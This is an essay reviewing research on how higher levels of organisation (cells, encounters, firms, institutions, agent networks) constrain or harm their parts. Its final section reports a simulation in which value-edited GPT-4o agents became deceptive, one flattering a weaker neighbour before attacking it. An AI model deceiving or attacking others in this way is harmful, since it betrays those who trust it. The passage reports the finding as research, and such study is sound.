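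The first step assumes that every task is equally likely, but organisms face some problems far more often than others. The step has some experimental support, since Bennett reports that a system that preferred weak policies outperformed one that preferred simple policies by 110 to 500 per cent. But those experiments didn't test delegation between levels.

The proof also has a gap in the step between levels, where it assumes that a lower-level policy that produces a larger vocabulary must be weaker. Suppose there are only two states of the world, and program x is true only in the first while program y is true in both. Policies x and y each appear in two statements (alone, and together with the other), so they are equally weak. But both statements containing x are true only in the first state, so x produces one program for the next level, while y produces two. The result therefore needs a further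 assumption, such as that different statements are always true in different sets of states.

Even with that repaired, a higher level can constrain a lower one weakly without delegating control to it. A puppet with many joints can move in many ways, but the puppeteer still decides how it moves. Bennett's proof concerns how much the lower level could do, and he relies on examples to show that it should also choose what it does. In one example, a swarm of drones fails if it loses the single drone that directs the others, but a swarm in which each drone controls itself can lose a drone and keep working.

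Bennett calls a system over-constrained if no correct policy exists at some level. Suppose one cell can survive under policies A, B or C, and another under C or D. They can cooperate under C. If a harsher environment or tighter control from above rules out C for the second cell, they no longer have a policy in common. The group can then continue only by shedding a part, and that part is free to pursue its own goals. Bennett compares this to cancer.

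The comparison describes one way a breakaway could happen, but Bennett offers no evidence that tumours start this way. In the selection account, a cell may break away because it faces too little constraint. Bennett's advice allows for this, since he would remove only constraints that the system doesn't need to stay intact, and it presumably needs to police mutated cells.

### Stable parts

Bennett wants adaptable parts, whereas Weinbaum and Veitas (2014), in *Synthetic Cognitive Development*, emphasise stable ones. In their model, agents at one scale interact, and some form clusters that act as single agents at the next scale up. They say that in most cases the lower-scale agents must have more stable properties than the higher-scale ones, because organisation is much less likely to arise from unstable parts. They also expect interactions to slow down at each higher scale. They assert both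 claims without proving them.

The first claim is plausible if it is about properties and not about how long each part lasts. The gut lining, for example, constantly loses cells but persists because the new ones behave like the old. The first claim is then compatible with Bennett's, because a part may have to change how it works to keep doing the same job. A muscle cell, for instance, switches fuels during a long run and keeps contracting.

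Weinbaum and Veitas also propose an index of whether a group forms a distinct agent. It is the group's integration, or how much its members' states depend on one another, divided by the information the group shares with everything outside it. Suppose three cells are each on half the time and always match. Their individual uncertainties add up to 3 bits, but their joint uncertainty is only 1 bit, so their integration is 2 bits. If the group shares 0.5 bits with its surroundings, the index is 4. If one cell starts to switch independently and the information shared with the surroundings stays the same, integration falls to 1 bit and the index falls to 2. Such a fall could reveal that a cell is breaking away before any damage is visible. But a high index isn't always healthy, since Weinbaum and Veitas note that a very tightly integrated group has few available states.

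### Conditions for keeping the levels together

Fast feedback is the condition with the clearest support from theory. The energy-store model showed that a correction can come too late, and that making it stronger doesn't always help. Suppose a system is 10 units above its target and at each step subtracts the full error it measured one step earlier. Its error then cycles through 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and never settles. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) adds that components are rarely both fast and accurate, so robust control depends on combining different kinds in layers, each suited to part of the task. In the body, TP53 can stop a damaged cell before it has many descendants, while the immune system may not act until there is a tumour to detect. This supports having quick local checks as well as slower general ones, though it doesn't show how fast either needs to be.

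The best biological evidence for local discretion comes from flatworms. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* describes worms whose heads degenerated in water containing barium, which blocks potassium channels. The worms then grew new heads that tolerated barium, after changes in the activity of only a handful of genes. Since a flatworm's brain is in its head, the old brain can hardly have directed the repair. Bennett also cites Nordbat 2, a peacekeeping force in Bosnia in the 1990s whose officers had unusual freedom to depart from orders. He says it was more effective than Dutch forces that followed stricter rules, but the two forces differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence. Discretion also carries a risk, because a cell that controls its own division may divide when it shouldn't.

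Shared fate has the strongest experimental support, from the amoebae that cooperated when they were closely related. Sharing signals is less reliable, as the gap junction results show. In the simulations in *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, cells that passed their stress on to others could at first pursue more distant goals than cells that didn't. This supports the idea that shared trouble encourages cooperation, but the evidence is limited to an initial advantage in simulated cells.

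There is less evidence for limits that the higher level cannot override, although bodies do contain some. After each beat, a heart muscle cell can't be triggered again until it has largely relaxed, so even a rapid series of signals can't hold the heart in one long contraction. People also can't normally hold their breath until they die. These limits protect functions on which both levels depend, but nobody has shown that without them, parts of the body would break away as a tumour does. Bennett makes a related proposal that systems that delegate control should have only the weakest constraint needed to stop control from becoming concentrated.

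A limit of this kind should protect different things in different systems. Many cancer cells have become resistant to the signals that trigger cell death, and an absolute right to survive would give cells the same protection. A safer limit for cells protects the tissue's ability to replace what it loses. That would be a poor rule for a firm or a country, because their parts are people.

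## Groups and institutions as the higher level

Couples, firms and states are levels of composition whose parts are people. The four-premise argument applies to them only if a group can have values that aren't simply those of its members. The smallest case is a meeting between two people.

### Encounters that sustain themselves

De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007), in *Participatory Sense-Making*, argue that an encounter between two people can become a self-sustaining process that neither controls. For example, two people walking towards each other in a narrow corridor may both step aside in the same direction, then both step back the other way. Each matching step keeps them face to face, which makes another matching step likely. The encounter continues although both want it to end. It stops when one of them does something different, such as inviting the other to go first.

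If value is an effect on viability, then when two people trying to pass in a corridor step to the same side, each matching step is good for the encounter and bad for both walkers. However, the encounter is a very weak example of a higher level, because much of the constraint on the walkers comes from the corridor, which the encounter does nothing to maintain. Feedback alone, as in a quarrel, seems enough to explain what happens.

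An encounter can also change what its participants think. De Jaegher and Di Paolo describe a conversation over a video link with a slight delay. One speaker praises a presentation, hears silence and takes it for disagreement, so she adds that it was good if you like that kind of work. Her listener, who may have liked it just as much, now gives a lukewarm reply, though neither of them meant to lower the verdict. De Jaegher and Di Paolo also mention Granic's research on parent-child relationships that deteriorate over the years although neither side wants this. These relationships are a closer example of the harm the four-premise argument is about.

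De Jaegher and Di Paolo define a social interaction as one in which at least two autonomous agents regulate how they affect each other, and this mutual influence sustains itself without destroying any agent's autonomy. If a torturer completely breaks a victim's autonomy, the interaction is no longer social. This only limits what counts as social, so a group could still destroy someone's autonomy. The definition does allow lesser losses, such as when an employee is dismissed during a conversation and loses that role but can still argue back. De Jaegher and Di Paolo limit their account to face-to-face encounters and say they are not explaining how societies form or change.

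### The perceptual-crossing experiment

In everyday encounters it is hard to separate what each person contributes from what arises between them. Auvray, Lenay and Stewart designed an experiment simple enough to record completely, described in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*. Lenay and Stewart (2012) give a detailed account of it in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions*.

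Ten pairs of people took part. The two members of a pair sat blindfolded in separate rooms, and each used a mouse to move along the same invisible line, 600 pixels long, whose ends joined to form a circle. Whenever they touched something on the line, they felt a tap on a finger of their free hand. The tap was always the same, and there were three things that could cause it:

- The partner, in which case both people felt a tap.
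- A fixed lure that stayed in one place.
- A mobile lure that followed the partner at a constant distance of 50 pixels. The partner felt nothing when someone touched it.

The mobile lure moved exactly as the partner did, so the only difference was that the partner could respond. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* compares meeting the partner to eye contact, and touching the lure to looking at someone who is looking away. Participants didn't know how the lure worked. Their task was to click whenever they thought they had met their partner. The results were:

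| | Partner | Mobile lure | Fixed lure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clicks | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| Share of taps felt | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Clicks relative to taps | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.33 |

Two-thirds of the clicks were correct, but people couldn't tell their partner from the mobile lure, which was the partner's copy. The last row shows that a tap from the lure was at least as likely to lead to a click as a tap from the partner. People could tell moving things from fixed ones, and they clicked on the partner more often than the lure because they met the partner more often. The partner accounted for 78 per cent of the taps from moving things and 74 per cent of the clicks on them.

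The frequent meetings came from how both people searched. After feeling a tap, a person usually reversed to find the object again. When two partners touched, both felt it and both reversed, so they kept crossing. When someone touched the mobile lure, the partner felt nothing and kept moving, and the lure moved too. Lenay and Stewart conclude that "the individuals fail whereas the collective action succeeds".

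Critics replied that this may have little to do with social understanding. Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014), in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, explain the objection that even a machine clicking at random would mostly click at the right moments, because partners spend so much time together. This slightly overstates the case, because people did avoid the fixed lure, but it is fair about the distinction between the partner and the copy.

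Lenay and Stewart then gave each kind of object its own sound and asked 20 people which sound belonged to their partner. The participants were right 65 per cent of the time in the first session and 85 per cent in the fourth. However, Froese and colleagues point out that participants could have succeeded just by noticing which moving object they heard more often.

Froese and colleagues removed the sounds and made the task cooperative. They told 17 pairs in Tokyo that they were teams and should help each other. Each player could click once in each of 15 one-minute trials, and nobody learned whether a click was correct. The median accuracy was 92 per cent. Players were nearly twice as likely to click after touching the partner (1.17 per cent of contacts) as after touching the copy (0.65 per cent), so frequent meetings no longer fully explained their accuracy. Both players clicked correctly in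 131 trials and only one did in 76. Players also reported a clearer sense of the other's presence when both were right, averaging 3.11 on a four-point scale compared with 2.75 when only one was. One player clicked correctly 11 times out of 11 but always reported no experience of the partner. *The Feeling Is Mutual*, which reports a later version of the experiment, also links a clear perception of the other person to mutual rather than one-sided recognition.

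These experiments are good evidence that a pattern between people can explain what each of them achieves, but they don't show that the pattern has values. The experimenters set the goal, the dance helped people reach it, and nobody was worse off for taking part. A better test would be to give people a reason to stay apart, such as payment, and see whether the dance continued. De Jaegher and Di Paolo mention a similar case, in which pairs of people tried to swing pendulums out of step but tended to fall into step when they could see each other. Yet two pendulum clocks on the same wall also fall into step, so a pattern can persist against its members' wishes without anything being good or bad for it.

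### When members can be replaced

An institution can survive the loss of everyone in it, whereas a conversation ends when either person leaves. A regiment that loses most of its soldiers in one battle may take in recruits and keep its name, flag and customs. This weakens the objection that a higher level would destroy its own support by harming its parts.

In the energy-store model, spending 8 units a step wore an agent out after 20 steps, whereas it could spend 5 indefinitely. Suppose the higher level can replace a failed agent with a fresh one at a cost of c units. If it wears out one agent after another, its average gain per step is:

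(160 − c) / 20 = 8 − c/20

This is better than 5 whenever c is less than 60. If a replacement takes 20 units, for example, the higher level gains 7 units a step for as long as replacements are available, even though an agent fails every 20 steps. Good feedback doesn't help here, because when the higher level gets an accurate warning that an agent is close to failing, it just starts recruiting a replacement.

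In the model, the higher level benefits from sparing its agents only if replacing them is expensive. Scarce skills, a strike or a legal duty to pay compensation can all raise that cost. Slavery in Jamaica is a grim historical comparison. On the island's sugar plantations in the eighteenth century, more enslaved people died than were born, and planters kept up their workforce by buying people shipped from Africa. After Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, some planters tried harder to keep infants and pregnant women alive. Deaths still exceeded births, so the higher cost of replacing people was no substitute for abolishing slavery.

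The informal *Notes on Compositional Agency* suggests that when a group's members are replaced, often little stays the same except the aim of continuing. People in a large group can't easily establish which values they all share, so they settle on keeping the group roughly as it is, the one thing everybody can expect the others to accept. Small groups may be able to sustain richer values. The notes' example is Kongō Gumi, a Japanese firm that lasted well over a thousand years, mostly as a fairly small family business. The argument is plausible, but one firm famous for its survival is weak evidence for it. If the argument is right, large institutions come closest to having a value of their own in the thin sense, because their members' decisions favour the institution's survival even when few members care about that survival for its own sake.

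### Whether only people have values

An individualist can reply that the planters, not the plantation, valued sugar more than lives. On this view, saying that a firm "wants" to grow is shorthand for saying that its owners want dividends, its managers want bonuses and its staff want secure jobs. The individualist can add that a group has no feelings and nothing to lose, and that talk of its values may help the people responsible escape blame.

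The claim that only people have values differs from methodological individualism, which Lenay and Stewart describe as the view that individual capacities must explain social interactions. The perceptual-crossing experiment is a problem for methodological individualism if that view ignores how one person's search affects another's. But the participants could all have had exactly the values they seemed to have, so the experiment doesn't count against the claim that only people have values.

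Votes make a better case against the individualist. Suppose a firm will introduce a night shift only if its orders require one, the work is safe and the staff accept it. Three directors vote on each condition:

| | Orders require it | Work is safe | Staff accept it | Own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No night shift |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No night shift |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No night shift |
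| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Night shift |

Suppose a firm will introduce a night shift if a majority of its three directors agrees that each of several conditions is met. Every condition passes by two votes to one, but each director rejects at least one of them, so the firm introduces a night shift that all three think it shouldn't have. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use such cases to argue that groups can be agents in their own right. An individualist can answer that the directors chose the voting rule and could change it, and that a decision nobody agrees with is still not a value. Both points seem right, but the case shows that one can't always work out what a group will do by asking what its members want.

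The individualist's case is strongest on what matters morally. When a firm ends, as with the lamplighters' trade, it is hard to say what is lost beyond what the people involved lose. But a group can still lead people towards what harms them, even if it has no values of its own. The individualist can also judge this harm more simply, because only benefits to other people could outweigh it.

### Theories that treat every level alike

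Some researchers want a theory that describes cells, people and firms as agents in the same terms. Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* calls for a mathematical theory of "superagents" composed of "subagents", such as a corporation and its departments. One reason Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, gives is that an AI system may itself contain parts that pursue different aims, such as being helpful and being harmless. His working test for a superagent is whether attributing beliefs and goals to the whole helps predict its behaviour, as it might for a corporation but not for a crowd in a shopping centre.

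Kulveit sets three requirements:

1. The theory must use the same type of mathematical object at every level. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract would fail, because a contract isn't an agent.
2. It must be expressive enough for real situations.
3. Its objects must represent something like goals and beliefs.

Kulveit wants a theory that can describe conflicts between levels, and cases in which a superagent gains agency at its subagents' expense. For example, a corporation might aim to make its employees more loyal. He also hopes the theory could explain what it would mean for a whole to be kind to its parts. So far he has listed these requirements but has no theory that meets them. He finds active inference promising because it expresses both goals and perceptions as beliefs.

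A reader of Kulveit's post proposed a small model in which a group has an intention if some goal would make its members' combined choice better than every alternative. Two agents each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. If both choose to toss, each may have a good reason, such as being unpredictable to an opponent. But no goal for the pair would make tossing the single best choice, because the average of four outcomes can't be better than the best of them. If one chooses heads and the other tails, the goal could be that combination itself. The model gives a clear test for collective intention but does not address harm.

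Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to do independent research, proposes what he calls coalitional agency. In a comment on Kulveit's post he objects to the word "hierarchical", because a theory could have three levels that each work differently. He wants a theory that stays true when one zooms in or out. His starting point is a problem with the usual way of combining agents, in which the group maximises a weighted average of its members' utilities, or measures of how much they get of what they want. Suppose Alice and Bob have 10 cakes to share, and each one's utility is the number of cakes they get. If Alice gets a cakes and her weight is w, the group's utility is:

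wa + (1 − w)(10 − a) = 10(1 − w) + (2w − 1)a

The group does best by giving everything to Alice if w is above 0.5, and to Bob if w is below 0.5. At 0.5, it is indifferent between all divisions. The group's preferences take no account of fairness. The problem is less severe if each extra cake matters less than the one before, since equal weights then favour an equal split.

A group of this kind can sacrifice one member for another. But if no member's weight is negative, the group can't do better while all its members do worse, so it can't represent an institution whose success is bad for everyone in it.

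Ngo instead proposes that the members bargain over a decision procedure, preferably one where each member does best by following it honestly. For instance, when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, the cutter has a reason to cut evenly. He also thinks active inference overlooks conflict within an agent, and suggests adding votes on goals, auctions for the right to carry out a plan, and markets in which subagents bet on their predictions. One possible voting rule picks an option at random, with probability proportional to its votes, so a 40 per cent minority would get its way 40 per cent of the time. He calls the work vague and tentative.

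Procedures can represent more kinds of harm than weighted averages can. The directors' vote, for example, is a procedure that produced a result every member rejected. Ngo's preferred procedures would give members some protection, though someone with no better option may do best by following a procedure that treats them badly. These procedures also protect only those who take part in the bargain, not the people an institution will recruit later. Another reader of Kulveit's post makes the related point that agents appear and dissolve all the time, and that a full theory would have to include this from the start. Kulveit asks more directly for a way to express a whole that harms its parts, while Ngo provides more of the tools for this but uses them mainly for conflicts among the parts.

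### Communities of language models

Researchers can change the values of artificial agents much more easily than those of people. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a community of 25 agents, each run by GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. Every day each agent chose one of three factories to work in, and the agents at each factory shared its output equally. They could also send messages, give resources away, attack one another or add new members. Each agent needed about one unit of resources a day to survive.

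A factory with n workers produced this fraction of its maximum output:

1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6)))

Six workers produced half the maximum and nine produced 71 per cent. Together the three factories could produce at most 25 units a day, which wasn't quite enough to feed everyone at the start, so the agents had to live partly on reserves.

Zhang and colleagues edited the agents' prompts to strengthen or remove one value at a time from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten. They gave the agents no roles or personalities. When they removed benevolence or security from every agent, the population soon collapsed. Strengthening power, a concern with status and control, kept the population low. Changing conformity made almost no difference.

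They also estimated how far the population could fall from its stable size before it would tend to keep shrinking. A larger margin means a more robust community:

| Value removed | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 |
| Power | 11.2 |
| Tradition | 21.4 |

Removing the value of power made the community more fragile, but strengthening it was also harmful. Strengthening tradition made agents more cooperative and their resources more equal, but it slightly reduced population growth, and the community was more robust without tradition. So a value can improve how members treat one another but be worse for the group by another measure. Benevolence also had drawbacks, since more benevolent agents flattered one another more and produced slightly less.

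The mixture of agents also mattered. Average population changed abruptly when about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence, even though the other three-quarters were unaltered. Agents also became more deceptive without benevolence. One picked out a weaker neighbour, sent it reassuring messages and then attacked. A well-behaved majority may not be enough if a minority can exploit its trust.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Prompts change behaviour only temporarily and may alter more than one value at once. Scarcity makes benevolence unusually important, and the tipping points depend on the model. GPT-5, which identified the agents' deception and flattery, may share some of GPT-4o's biases. The researchers also give values only to individuals. They show that these values affect the group, which is upward causation, and they judge the group by standards they chose themselves,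 such as population size.

Auber (2026), in *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, looked for influence that the designers hadn't assigned to anyone. Each agent controlled a 20-by-20-pixel square of a canvas that all of them could see. The agents had equal positions in the network and no common goal. Auber varied the limits on how they processed information, but not their values. Without limits, 25 agents drew elaborate pictures that didn't fit together. When they had to keep their descriptions short, their pictures began to converge, and some agents attracted more attention than others. In the last phase, agents predicted the state of the canvas and could see how accurate the others' predictions were. The best predictors gained followers, and the ranking reinforced itself.

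Auber concludes that designing each agent well isn't enough to align a network of agents with human values. The last phase is weak evidence for this because its rules made the ranking visible and encouraged agents to imitate the leaders. The phase with short descriptions is stronger evidence because it had no ranking, but Auber describes all the experiments as preliminary. People using the same kind of canvas have shown similar effects. At the Centre Pompidou in Paris, one participant left his square black and did nothing more, and everyone else's patterns soon reorganised around it.

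Neither study tests whether a group can preserve a pattern that harms its members. Researchers could test this by replacing the agents one at a time during a run. If newcomers who lacked the original agents' history adopted a harmful custom or ranking, and it survived after all the original agents had gone, the group would have preserved it, as an institution can.
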